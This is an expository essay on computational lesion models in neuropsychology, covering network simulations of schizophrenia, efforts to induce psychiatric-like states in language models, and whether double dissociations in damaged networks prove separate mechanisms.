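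The agreement is also better evidence for a problem with context than for low gain. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber acknowledged that removing some of the context units, making their activity decay faster or adding noise to them could have similar effects. They preferred gain because of what dopamine seemed to do to neurons. But most of the evidence for that came from the striatum, not the prefrontal cortex, where studies had mostly found inhibition. They suspected that those studies had used too much dopamine. Because their models succeeded, they predicted that dopamine changes gain in the prefrontal cortex too. Until someone confirms that prediction, it gives little reason to prefer low gain to the alternatives.

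Another proposed experiment would vary the time between letters in the letter test. With a second or less, patients should do only a little worse than healthy people. With five seconds, healthy people should improve and patients should get worse, because they have to hold the previous letter in mind for longer. This result would be good evidence for a problem with context, but it would not show that low gain is the cause, since faster decay predicts the same result.

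Cohen's group later proposed a different cause. *Cognition and control in schizophrenia* still attributes patients' difficulties to a problem with context, but explains that problem by noise in the dopamine system, which lets information into the prefrontal cortex at the wrong times.

### Pruning a speech network

In 1997 the psychiatrists Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan used a neural network to study hallucinated voices. The network recognised spoken words from imperfect input, and had a working-memory component that carried information about earlier words. A listener who has followed a sentence can often use this kind of information to guess a word they didn't hear clearly.

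Hoffman and McGlashan suspected that schizophrenia results from too much of the pruning that normally happens in adolescence. They removed connections from their network's working-memory component by a "Darwinian" rule, which spared the stronger ones. Recognition improved until they had removed about 65% of the connections. Beyond that it got worse, and the network began to output a word that nobody had presented, which they treated as a hallucinated voice. Researchers who rebuilt the network in 2005 found a similar pattern. Correct detection rose from 68% to 91% when they removed 60% of the connections, and false words became more frequent when they removed 80% to 95%.

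The improvement may explain why adolescents lose so many connections, and why the process might sometimes go too far. Hoffman and McGlashan also simulated the death of whole neurons. Losing a few also improved recognition, but losing too many did not produce false words. So in this network, severe damage alone was not enough to cause hallucinations.

However, the network had only 148 units and could hallucinate only one word, as Hoffman and McGlashan acknowledged in *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply*. They were answering Irwin Feinberg, whose letter *Mechanisms of Hallucinations* had criticised the model as too simple. Feinberg thought that voices arise when the brain fails to register that it produced some activity itself. Hoffman and McGlashan pointed out that only one study had tested this directly in schizophrenia, with a negative result. But the best evidence from patients for their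 own explanation came from a study they had not yet published.

A later version of their model showed that reproducing hallucinated voices in a network is not enough to identify their cause. According to the review *Hallucinations*, in 2006 they produced hallucinated speech either by pruning too many connections or by changing the units' responses to simulate too much dopamine. They then used a task in which people repeat blurred speech as they hear it to compare the damaged networks with patients who heard voices. The network that best matched the patients had too many connections removed and a *reduced* effect of dopamine, which partly compensated for the pruning.

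### A contest between eight causes

Bayes' rule shows how much a resemblance should count when there are several possible causes. Suppose that a network reproduces a symptom, and we want to compare two disturbances, A and B:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × P(symptom | A) / P(symptom | B)

If excessive pruning and excessive dopamine are equally likely to produce voices, we can't use the voices to infer which of the two is responsible. A modeller who tries only pruning can estimate how likely pruning is to produce voices, but not how likely excessive dopamine is to produce them. To distinguish the two causes, the modeller has to find behaviour that one is more likely to produce than the other.

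Hoffman later worked with the computer scientists Uli Grasemann and Risto Miikkulainen on *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia* (2011), a study meant to compare causes in this way. They used DISCERN, a system of neural networks that Miikkulainen had designed to read, store and retell stories. They taught it 28 simple stories, according to Discover magazine. Some were autobiographical, and others were about crimes unconnected to the storyteller. Each story had a code for its emotional tone.

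They then damaged DISCERN in eight ways, each based on a proposed cause of schizophrenia. *Evaluating computational models of language disturbance in schizophrenia*, an earlier report on the project, lists lost connections, distorted working memory and overactive word meanings among the candidates. Another was "hyperlearning", an abnormally high learning rate, which means a larger step size η in the training formula for connectionist models. The idea came from a theory that excess dopamine makes unimportant events seem significant, so the brain learns too much from them.

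For comparison, 20 healthy people and 37 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder heard a story and retold it after a delay. The researchers compared people and networks on how much they remembered and what kinds of mistakes they made, such as giving an action to the wrong character or straying into another story. All eight disturbances could match the healthy people equally well. Hyperlearning matched the patients better than the other seven did, by a statistically significant margin.

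The hyperlearning network also mixed up characters from its autobiographical stories with characters from the crime stories. The researchers compared this to delusions in which patients believe they are part of events that have nothing to do with them. Such mixing is plausible because DISCERN, as the University of Texas at Austin explained, does not store its stories as distinct units. Training that changes the weights too much for one story can therefore corrupt another.

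This is a stronger design than damaging a network in one way and finding a resemblance. All eight disturbances were compared with the same patients on the same measures, so the poorer results of the others count in favour of hyperlearning. Miikkulainen said in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia* that the researchers had expected pruning to do best. Hoffman had defended that explanation for years, so they are unlikely to have set up the comparison to favour hyperlearning.

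But this comparison could only identify the best of the causes tested. If the real cause was not among the eight, hyperlearning could have fit best only because it resembled the real cause more than the others did. Patients may also have several problems at once, as in the 2006 simulation that combined pruning with reduced dopamine effects. Other models suggest further candidates. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia*, for example, proposes that the brain's attractors are too unstable, so patients' thoughts jump too easily from one concept to another.

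Researchers also have to choose how severe to make each disturbance, and a disturbance with more adjustable settings has more chances to match the patients by luck. A fairer test would choose the settings using one group of patients, then check which disturbance best predicts another group's errors. Even then, the ranking might depend on DISCERN's design, just as the most vulnerable connections in the reading networks varied with their design. Grasemann himself said in Live Science's *Schizophrenic Simulation*, "You can't really prove anything with a computer model like this."

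### Looking for disorders in language models

Researchers have recently begun to look for psychiatric disorders in large language models. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started from a theory that a disorder consists of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, guilt might cause a low mood, which causes hopelessness, which causes more guilt. They tested twelve models for such loops among six symptoms of depression and six of mania.

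Researchers first used labelled sentences to find a pattern of internal activity in the model for each symptom. Adding more of this pattern while the model was writing, a technique called steering, made its text express the symptom more strongly. They then had the model answer 30 questions about its symptoms 50 times. The prompt for each question included the model's previous answers to the other 29 questions but left out its previous answer to that one, so the model could not copy it.

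Lee and colleagues steered the model towards one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. Other symptoms of the same disorder also became stronger, and many persisted after the steering ended. The effects were larger in bigger models. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that language models contain loops of symptoms like those in the theory.

A simpler explanation for the persistence is that the prompt still contained 29 gloomy answers from the previous round when the steering stopped, and a model trained to predict text will tend to continue in the same tone. Lee and colleagues considered explanations of this kind, including the possibility that the model was playing a character, and argued that these were either compatible with their own explanation or fit the data less well. But if a tendency to write consistent text is enough to keep the symptoms going, their persistence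 doesn't show that the model has anything more specific in common with a depressed person.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains why this problem is so common. Language models learn from text that includes psychiatry textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts. In one experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and lower again after reading a relaxation exercise. It may have entered a state like anxiety, or it may have given the answers that its training text made likely.

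Schulz and Scheuber tested how predictable these results were. They showed the texts to three language models from other developers and asked what a person would score after reading them. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had a state resembling anxiety or was only predicting how a person would score, since either might produce the same answers.

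They then used three criteria to audit 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. The table shows how many studies received each rating.

| Criterion | What a study has to show | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What happened to the machine caused the change | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | Only a process shared with people explains the change | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
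| Correspondence | The change fits one theory of that process better than its rivals | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to the one remaining study. "Contradicted" means a study's own data supported another explanation. In twelve of those thirteen studies, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. None of the studies of models trained on text included a test to rule out this kind of explanation. Two language models rated the studies. They agreed closely on the overall classification but less well on the alternatives criterion, and no human coder had checked the ratings.

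The correspondence criterion and the DISCERN contest both address the problem that different causes can produce the same symptom. But the criterion requires more than the best fit, because researchers have to work out what each theory predicts and find an intervention for which the predictions differ.

Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with a lesion-like experiment on rats. Rats given shocks they cannot stop often fail to escape later shocks that they could escape. One explanation was that they had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Another was that long exposure to shocks makes any rat passive unless it learns that it has control. Both explanations fitted decades of experiments. In 2005 Amat and colleagues temporarily silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that *could* stop the shocks. These rats still learned to stop them, but the next day they were as passive as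 rats that had never had control. This favoured the second explanation, because under the first, rats that had learned to stop the shocks should not have become passive.

Only three of the 43 studies compared a named psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive. Fradkin and colleagues compared two explanations of disorganised speech in psychosis and found that neither fully matched their results. Chalmers and colleagues compared lost connections with faulty reward processing as causes of depression, but they counted symptoms afterwards instead of working out in advance what each theory predicted. The third study, Schulz's own, found that small language models learned a new task faster if their earlier rewards had depended on what they did, but it did not test whether a description of that history would have had the same effect.

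### When a lesion avoids the problem of training text

Researchers can give lesioned and undamaged models exactly the same input, so the input cannot explain any difference in their responses. The same reasoning applies to language models lesioned to imitate aphasia. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber's older networks also could not have learned patients' errors from descriptions of schizophrenia, because they were not trained on any.

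However, identical input doesn't rule out every other explanation. The lesion may have made the model worse at everything, so researchers also need to test abilities that the supposed disorder should leave alone. The lesion may also have strengthened a character that the model learned from text. Researchers can test this by finding the internal feature that represents the character, removing it, and seeing whether the symptoms remain.

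Steering is more vulnerable to this objection than cutting connections is, because researchers usually derive the added pattern from text about the very state they want to produce. Lee and colleagues derived theirs from sentences that expressed symptoms. Also, once the steered answers had entered the prompt, the steered and unsteered models no longer had the same input.

Further training raises a similar difficulty. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained two language models to choose depressed or paranoid responses to everyday situations. For each disorder, they used 1,000 examples that another language model had written from official diagnostic criteria. During training, the models had to output only the number of the chosen response, yet they later completed unrelated sentence openings such as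 "I feel" in more negative or suspicious ways.

This shows that training on choices can affect how a model writes in general. But the options described depressed and paranoid behaviour, so the models may have learned to imitate a kind of person already described in the text they were first trained on. Schulz and Scheuber suggest putting the same examples in the prompt of a copy that hasn't been trained on them. If the copy changes in the same way, the effect may come from reading about the disorder. If it doesn't change, training has probably done something more, provided the copy can use such examples at all. Even then, training might have strengthened a character the model could already imitate, which would need a separate test.

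## Does a double dissociation prove that there are two mechanisms?

Psychologists have generally trusted a double dissociation more than a single lesion, because it is hard to see how one mechanism could fail in two opposite ways. In a well-known example, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM, who afterwards could not retain new events but could still repeat six digits in order, as Davies recounts. Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem, with a very short memory span but normal long-term learning. HM's case alone fits the older model in which new material has to pass through short-term memory first, since he may have lost only the later stage. The two cases together are easier to explain if each kind of memory depends on something the other doesn't need.

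The inference is strongest when each patient performs normally on one task and very badly on the other, when their injuries are in different places, and when the differences are too large to be due to chance. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) explains that this is supposed to show that each task uses at least one component that the other does not, even if they share most of their machinery. Some psychologists claimed more, including Oscar Marin and colleagues, who wrote in 1976 that double dissociations should at the very least yield "a taxonomy of functional subsystems".

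A double dissociation can occur even when two processes share nearly every step. In *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. The body digests both foods in nearly the same way, but someone who knew nothing about digestion might infer from these two cases that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

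The inference also relies on the assumption of modularity, that cognition is made up of discrete components. According to *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, psychologists used to describe cognitive architecture this way. Researchers can test the inference without that assumption by lesioning a neural network whose design they know.

### Two tasks and one resource

Which of two tasks is more impaired can change with the amount of damage, even if both depend on exactly the same thing. Suppose both need a network's connections, but task 1 tolerates moderate damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily. The scores below are invented.

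| Connections lost | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 15% | 99 | 85 |
| 30% | 95 | 70 |
| 45% | 55 | 55 |
| 60% | 10 | 40 |
| 75% | 2 | 25 |

A patient who has lost 30% of the connections scores 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2. A patient who has lost 60% scores 10 and 40. The first patient does much better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but both have the same kind of damage to the same system, and the second has more of it. Shallice called a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact.

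He also proposed excluding this artefact by comparing the two patients with each other on each task, as well as comparing each patient's own two scores. In the table, the patient with less damage is better at both tasks. If damage never improves performance, this will be true of any two patients who differ only in how much of one resource they have left. So a resource artefact of this kind cannot explain a crossover, in which each patient clearly outperforms the other on one task. Davies adds that a normal score from each patient on their better task is not enough, because the differences between the patients may still be too small to be reliable.

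The patients KT and WB seem to pass this test. KT, who had surface dyslexia, was far better at non-words, and WB, who had phonological dyslexia, was apparently far better at irregular words.

Shallice's test depends on the assumption that having more of a resource never makes performance worse, which may be false. Davies describes a network in which Christopher Kello and colleagues varied only the gain of the hidden units, the kind of setting that Cohen and Servan-Schreiber had lowered in their models of schizophrenia. The network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rule at low gain, and better on the exceptions at high gain, so varying a single setting produced both halves of a double dissociation.

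In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test, called reversed association. Each patient is a point on a graph, with task 1 scores on one axis and task 2 scores on the other. If a single quantity determines both scores, and each score only ever rises or only ever falls as that quantity increases, the points must lie on a curve that always rises or always falls. Any two points fit such a curve, so the test needs at least three patients. If three patients score 50 on task 1 and 40 on task 2, 70 and 60, and 90 and 30, both scores rise from the first patient to the second, but only the task 1 score rises from the second to the third while the task 2 score falls, so no single quantity of this kind could determine all three patients' scores.

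A reversed association shows that the patients differ in at least two ways, but two kinds of damage to one system could produce one. The test can also fail if performance is best at a middle setting. For instance, Kello's group trained their network at an intermediate gain, so raising or lowering the gain might harm both kinds of item.

### Concrete and abstract words

CAV, the patient who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, forms a crossover with a patient called PW, who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the inference that people have separate modules for the two kinds of word, using the network that he and Shallice had built to study deep dyslexia. Bullinaria gives the number of units in each layer:

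```
letters (32) → hidden (10) → meaning (98) → hidden (10) → sounds (61)
                                 ↕                            ↕
                           clean-up (10)                clean-up (10)
```

Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the first hidden layer severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to their clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. As in the earlier study, concrete words relied more on the clean-up loop and abstract words on the path from the letters.

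The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although someone who reasoned from these two lesions as psychologists had reasoned from CAV and PW would infer them. Every connection helped to process both kinds of word. But the two lesion sites did different jobs. The path from the letters produced a rough version of the meaning, and the loop refined it. The double dissociation was a good sign of this difference in function, though it would be a mistake to name the functions after the categories of word that the researchers happened to test.

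Bullinaria therefore thinks that he and Plaut disagree mainly about the word "module". Jerry Fodor's modules are innate and sealed off from most of the rest of the mind, whereas Max Coltheart's need not be. Bullinaria suggests that modellers would cause less confusion if they avoided the word.

Plaut's lesions also varied in a way that this explanation doesn't cover. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that damage to the path from the letters mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up path mainly impaired concrete ones, but random lesions at either site could have the opposite effect. Two patients could then show a double dissociation after losing different connections in the same pathway, and in that case it would not even show that the network has two parts with different jobs.

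Malharin and colleagues tested whether this would also happen in a simpler network, with no hidden or clean-up units. It had 51 letter units connected directly to 113 units for features of meaning, which were also all connected to one another. They trained ten versions, with different starting weights, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words until performance was about equally good on both kinds. They then removed between 10% and 80% of either the connections from letters to meaning or those among the meaning units. They did this to ten copies of each version for each site and level of damage, giving 100 simulated patients per condition.

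Damage between letters and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units always impaired concrete words more, apart from a few borderline cases after light damage. Malharin and colleagues suggest that concrete words share many features, so the network needs these connections to keep their meanings apart.

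The replication supports Plaut's claim about the first site, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence from a pair like CAV and PW. Malharin and colleagues measured the distance between the network's output and the correct meaning, and counted any network in which concrete words had the larger average distance, however small the difference. The average for abstract words also came from only 20 words, so a few unusual ones could shift it. The measure may also partly explain the one-sided result at the second site, because a concrete word has more features to lose and so can end up further from its correct meaning.

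### Accidents in small networks

Bullinaria and Chater had already found double dissociations within single networks, but they doubted that larger networks would show them. One of their networks had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. It learned to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, except that if the first four digits were all the same, it had to flip the last three. The main rule covered 224 of the 256 possible strings, and the exception covered the other 32. They damaged the trained network in several ways and counted its errors.

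| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Scaling all the weights together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The two connections give an extreme double dissociation, but it would be wrong to call one the connection for the rule and the other the connection for the exception. Bullinaria and Chater argue that such parts have no identifiable function of their own, but affect the output so much that the network cannot work properly without them.

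Dissociations appeared even in networks with completely random weights, which had learned nothing. In 10,000 such cases, a standard statistical test should have found a difference significant at the 1-in-1,000 level about 10 times, but it found one 293 times. The test assumes that errors on different strings are independent, but a single unit in a network affects many strings at once.

Bullinaria describes later work in which the two of them found that these double dissociations disappeared as they made the networks larger. Only a single dissociation remained, in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. The reason involves how each output unit adds up weighted contributions from the hidden units. In Bullinaria's example, an output that should be on counts as correct if the total is above 2.2, which corresponds to an activation of 0.9.

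Training on one regular item also helps the others, so regular items end up further above this threshold. Suppose the total is 6 for a regular item and 3 for an irregular one, and that each total consists of a hundred small contributions. Removing 30% of the hidden units will reduce the totals to about 4.2 and 2.1, so the network will still get the regular item right but will get the irregular one wrong. A random lesion is very unlikely to have the opposite effect.

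In a small network, the total of 6 for the regular item might instead consist of 10 from one hidden unit and −4 from all the others. Removing that one unit would leave −4, a completely wrong answer. Bullinaria's check is to compare each contribution with the total:

contribution ratio = (weight × activation of the hidden unit) / total input to the output unit

If these ratios are all far below 1, no single unit can act as a module on its own. Many of the ratios in Bullinaria's network were greater than 1 when it had 30 hidden units, but very few were when it had 100. He concluded that modellers may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum needed to learn the task.

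By this standard, some of the reversals in the models of concrete and abstract words may have been accidents. Plaut's hidden layers had only 10 units each. In the network that Malharin and colleagues built, a four-letter word activates only four letter units, so each meaning unit gets just four direct contributions from the spelling, and losing one can matter a great deal. This may be why either kind of word could be more impaired after damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, but not after damage to the much denser connections among the meaning units.

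Larger networks that show no double dissociations may still have modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 that serve both. Removing 40 units at random would miss the division module completely only about once in 200,000 times, so nearly every random lesion of that size would damage both modules. A stroke is more likely to damage only one if the brain keeps units with the same function close together.

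### Frequency, regularity and other confounds

In 1993 Virginia Marchman published a network that seemed to contradict the rule that regular items survive damage better. It learned to produce the past tenses of English verbs, and after damage it lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones. Bullinaria traced this to her training set, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent items, like regular ones, are quicker to learn and harder to lose, so the effect Marchman had attributed to regularity was mainly due to frequency.

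Bullinaria confirmed this with his own network. When he presented some irregular items 20 times as often as some regular ones, the network learned the frequent irregular items first and kept them longer after damage. He then trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. By adjusting this ratio, he could produce a dissociation in either direction.

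Bullinaria found both patterns at a ratio of about 30. Light damage mostly impaired the regular items, and heavy damage mostly impaired the irregular ones. With only one type of damage, this would be another resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates. Combining the two types of damage at carefully chosen levels produced a true crossover in a network with 100 hidden units and no separate parts for regular and irregular items.

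This went further than his earlier work with Chater, which had suggested that such networks could produce only single dissociations. The result required a precise balance, but languages may come close to it by themselves. Mary Hare and Jeffrey Elman showed in 1995 how rare irregular words tend to become regular or die out over time, while common ones survive. The surviving irregular words are therefore unusually frequent, so researchers who compare them with regular words will often be comparing frequencies too.

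A double dissociation can also arise when only one of the two cases involves damage to the system. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network on past tenses, which it normally learned perfectly. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs but only 22% of exceptions. When they left the network intact but hid the regular ending from it 60% of the time, to imitate children who have trouble hearing the ending, it learned 97% of exceptions but only 38% of regular verbs.

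The second network's only problem was the input it had received. McClelland and Lupyan do not defend the details as a realistic model of children, whose hearing problems would also affect some exceptions. But the example shows how two different problems in the same kind of network can produce a double dissociation.

Chater describes another possibility, that people have a back-up for one task but not the other. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can no longer write neatly on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the right hand and the legs, so we can infer from the contrast which injuries people can work around, but not which parts each task normally uses.

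### The two ends of one distribution

The researchers in these experiments could see every lesion they made, whereas readers of the patient literature see mostly the striking cases. Juola and Plunkett (1998) argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network are just "the expected tails of a standard bell curve".

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that researchers randomly lesion one system 200 times and each time subtract its score on task 2 from its score on task 1. The differences average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The researchers count a difference of at least 20 points as a dissociation, so they are looking for cases at least two standard deviations from the average. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies that far out on each side:

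200 × 0.023 ≈ 4.6 dissociations in each direction

The chance of finding at least one dissociation in each direction is about 98%. If the researchers publish only the clearest case in each direction, readers will see an impressive double dissociation but not the other 198 lesions.

The result depends on the tasks being equally vulnerable. If the lesions lower task 2 by 10 points more than task 1 on average, about 32 of the 200 will pass the criterion with task 2 worse. The expected number with task 1 worse is 0.27.

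In 2006 Plunkett and Bandelow found an even more lopsided result in a network that produced plurals and past tenses. Davies reports that they lesioned it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of its connections each time. They counted a dissociation if the network kept at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50% on the other. By this standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, while only one did the reverse.

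Counting the cases in each direction can therefore be more informative than finding a single pair. A single mechanism that handles one task more robustly than the other should produce one kind of dissociation much more often. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that theories with separate modules do not generally predict such an imbalance. This comparison is hard to make in patients because researchers would need to know how many they had tested without finding a dissociation.

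Short tests make extreme differences more common. Suppose a patient would get half the items right on each of two tasks in the long run. If each test has 20 items, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Retesting the patient with new items can help detect such chance differences. But it cannot show whether the injury happened to fall in an unusual place within a single system, because the patient still has the same injury.

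### Davies's defence

Davies accepts that one mechanism can produce a double dissociation, but he denies that this undermines the study of patients. On his account, neuropsychologists inferred modules as the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do, rather than deducing them from double dissociations by a special rule. Before connectionist models offered alternatives, theories were only diagrams of boxes and arrows, and separate boxes were often the only serious explanation, so the inference could look like a deduction.

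This means that the important question is how much more likely the double dissociation would be with two mechanisms than with one. Davies takes an estimate for one mechanism from Plunkett and Bandelow's results. If we choose two of their lesioned networks at random, the chance of getting one of each kind is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

He suggests lesioning a two-route network in the same way to estimate the other probability. If the result is higher, the double dissociation favours two routes. The evidence as a whole might still favour one route if there were strong enough prior reasons to believe in it.

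But researchers do not choose their famous patients at random. If 200 patients had random lesions like those in Plunkett and Bandelow's network, the chance of finding at least one patient of each kind would be about 1 in 80, roughly 9,000 times Davies's figure. His method is sound, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many patients the researchers could choose from.

A result can be useful without refuting every rival theory. In *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, Chatham and Badre (2014) argue that a brain imaging result that is merely consistent with a theory should still increase our confidence in it if the result was more likely under that theory than under its rivals. The location of an injury can provide the same kind of support. Plunkett and Bandelow agree that a double dissociation is better evidence for separate mechanisms if the two patients' lesions do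 not overlap. This restores a condition from Teuber's original definition that cognitive neuropsychologists had dropped.

Davies is right that a double dissociation can be good evidence without being a proof. But his defence removes much of its appeal, because a researcher who reports two patients with opposite deficits still has to consider how a single system might have produced them, and how often.

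### Looking for two mechanisms in recent networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid some of these problems. They can increase the damage step by step and measure both performance curves, which makes a resource artefact easy to spot. They can also report every lesion. But selection is again a problem if they search a large model for its most selective parts. If someone ablated 1,000 attention heads one at a time, and the effects had the same distribution as in the calculation above, about 23 heads would pass the 20-point criterion in each direction. Testing these heads on new text could confirm that their effects were real, but not that the heads belonged to two separate mechanisms.

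*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a double dissociation and did not find one. Psychologists have proposed two routes for repeating a word just heard. One retrieves familiar words from memory, and the other converts the sounds directly into speech, which also works for made-up words. Dager and colleagues trained a fairly small recurrent network on 30,000 English words without building in either route. It learned to repeat all of them, and it repeated 97.25% of the made-up test words.

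Removing one unit at a time produced 128 damaged networks. If two routes had emerged, some lesions might have mainly affected real words and others mainly made-up ones. Instead, every lesion either affected both about equally or harmed made-up words more. This is only a single dissociation, and it could have arisen because made-up words were harder, since the intact network already made more errors on them.

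The experiment was a reasonable test for routes that depend on individual units, but a route might depend on many units, none of which is essential. Dager and colleagues report all 128 lesions, so they cannot have created the pattern by selecting extreme cases. They acknowledge that failing to find a double dissociation does not show that the network has only one route. Removing one unit caused errors on up to 80% of both kinds of word. Without it, the network stopped too early, so it had particular trouble with long words. The unit seemed to matter for completing a word, whether or not the word was real.

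Large language models let researchers look for separate parts on a much larger scale. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish weights that matter for several languages from those that matter mainly for one. They trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese or French. For each language, they scored every weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its error gradients during this training. They set to zero either the 1% of weights with the highest combined scores across languages or the 1% whose importance was most specific to one language.

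Cui and colleagues also tested language ability, but their main measure was how well the models predicted brain activity. They used scans from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. For each point in the brain, they fitted a formula that predicted its activity from the model's internal activity on the same passage, then tested the formula on scans they had not used to fit it.

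Removing the shared weights reduced the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Removing the weights specific to one language had smaller effects, which were greatest for native speakers of that language. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a shared core with specialised parts embedded in it.

The language-specific lesions are the closer equivalent of a double dissociation. The English lesion harmed predictions for English speakers more than the Chinese lesion did, and the reverse was true for Chinese speakers. This crossover cannot be explained simply by one language being more fragile than the other. Differences between the groups' scanners or recordings cannot easily explain it either, because the lesions were compared within each group. It is also unlikely to be entirely an accident of one model, since the averaged results from six models showed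 selective effects too, although the detailed comparison of matched and mismatched lesions comes from only one model.

These controls do not show that the languages have separate mechanisms. Cui and colleagues chose the weights because they were especially important for one language, so some selectivity was expected. The same weights may serve all three languages to different degrees, much as both pathways in Plaut's network served both kinds of word. Cui and colleagues note that "language-specific" weights may be used by more than one language. The English lesion also affected the results for French speakers more than those for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected the results for English speakers more than those for Chinese speakers, which suggests that the mechanisms overlap.

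The evidence for the shared core has a different weakness. Cui and colleagues compared this lesion with random ablation, which helps to rule out that removing the same number of weights anywhere would have had the same effect. But the lesion almost completely destroyed one model's ability to predict text, so its worse prediction of brain activity could be a result of general collapse. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. They recommend varying the percentage of weights removed and comparing lesions of different weights that do equal harm to the model's general language ability.

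## When an ability is lost, did the damaged part carry it out?

A stroke that takes away an ability may have destroyed the part of the brain that carried it out, or only something that part needed. Neuropsychologists usually set the second possibility aside by making the locality assumption, which is that the undamaged parts still work as they did before. If they do, the damaged part must have carried out the lost ability.

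Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that the assumption that damage to one component of the mind leaves the others working as before is probably false in general. It makes sense if the components work independently, but if they constantly influence one another, damage to one will change what the others do. Farah thought this interactive view explained three well-known disorders more plausibly. One was the loss of knowledge about living things, which she had already reproduced in a damaged network.

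### Losing knowledge of living things

In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four patients who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, an infection of the brain, but were much worse at identifying animals and plants than objects. Farah and McClelland (1991) give some of the patients' scores in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. Patient JBR could define 79% of nonliving things from their spoken names but only 8% of living things. JBR defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but answered "don't know" for a parrot. Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy found the opposite pattern in patients who had had large strokes in the left hemisphere. Their patient YOT matched 86% of spoken animal names to the right picture, but only 67% of object names.

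The patients' losses did not exactly follow the line between living and nonliving things. Warrington and Shallice's patients also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, and one of the stroke patients still knew about bridges and windmills. Warrington and her colleagues therefore suggested that the brain separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they do or are for, rather than knowledge of living things from knowledge of nonliving things. We tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by its appearance, and a desk from other furniture mainly by its use. Losing visual knowledge would then impair knowledge of living things most.

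If these patients had lost only visual knowledge, they should still know that cows give milk. But a patient tested by Caterina Silveri and Guido Gainotti identified only 58% of animals from non-visual descriptions, such as "king of the jungle", that healthy people had rated easy.

To measure how much each kind of knowledge matters, Farah and McClelland asked 42 students to read dictionary definitions and underline either the words about a thing's appearance or the words about what it does or is for. They then built a network that roughly preserved the resulting ratios.

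| | Visual descriptions | Functional descriptions | Ratio | Visual units in the network | Functional units in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average living thing | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Average nonliving thing | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

Warrington's suggestion was only half right, since visual descriptions were more common even for nonliving things. The margin was just much smaller.

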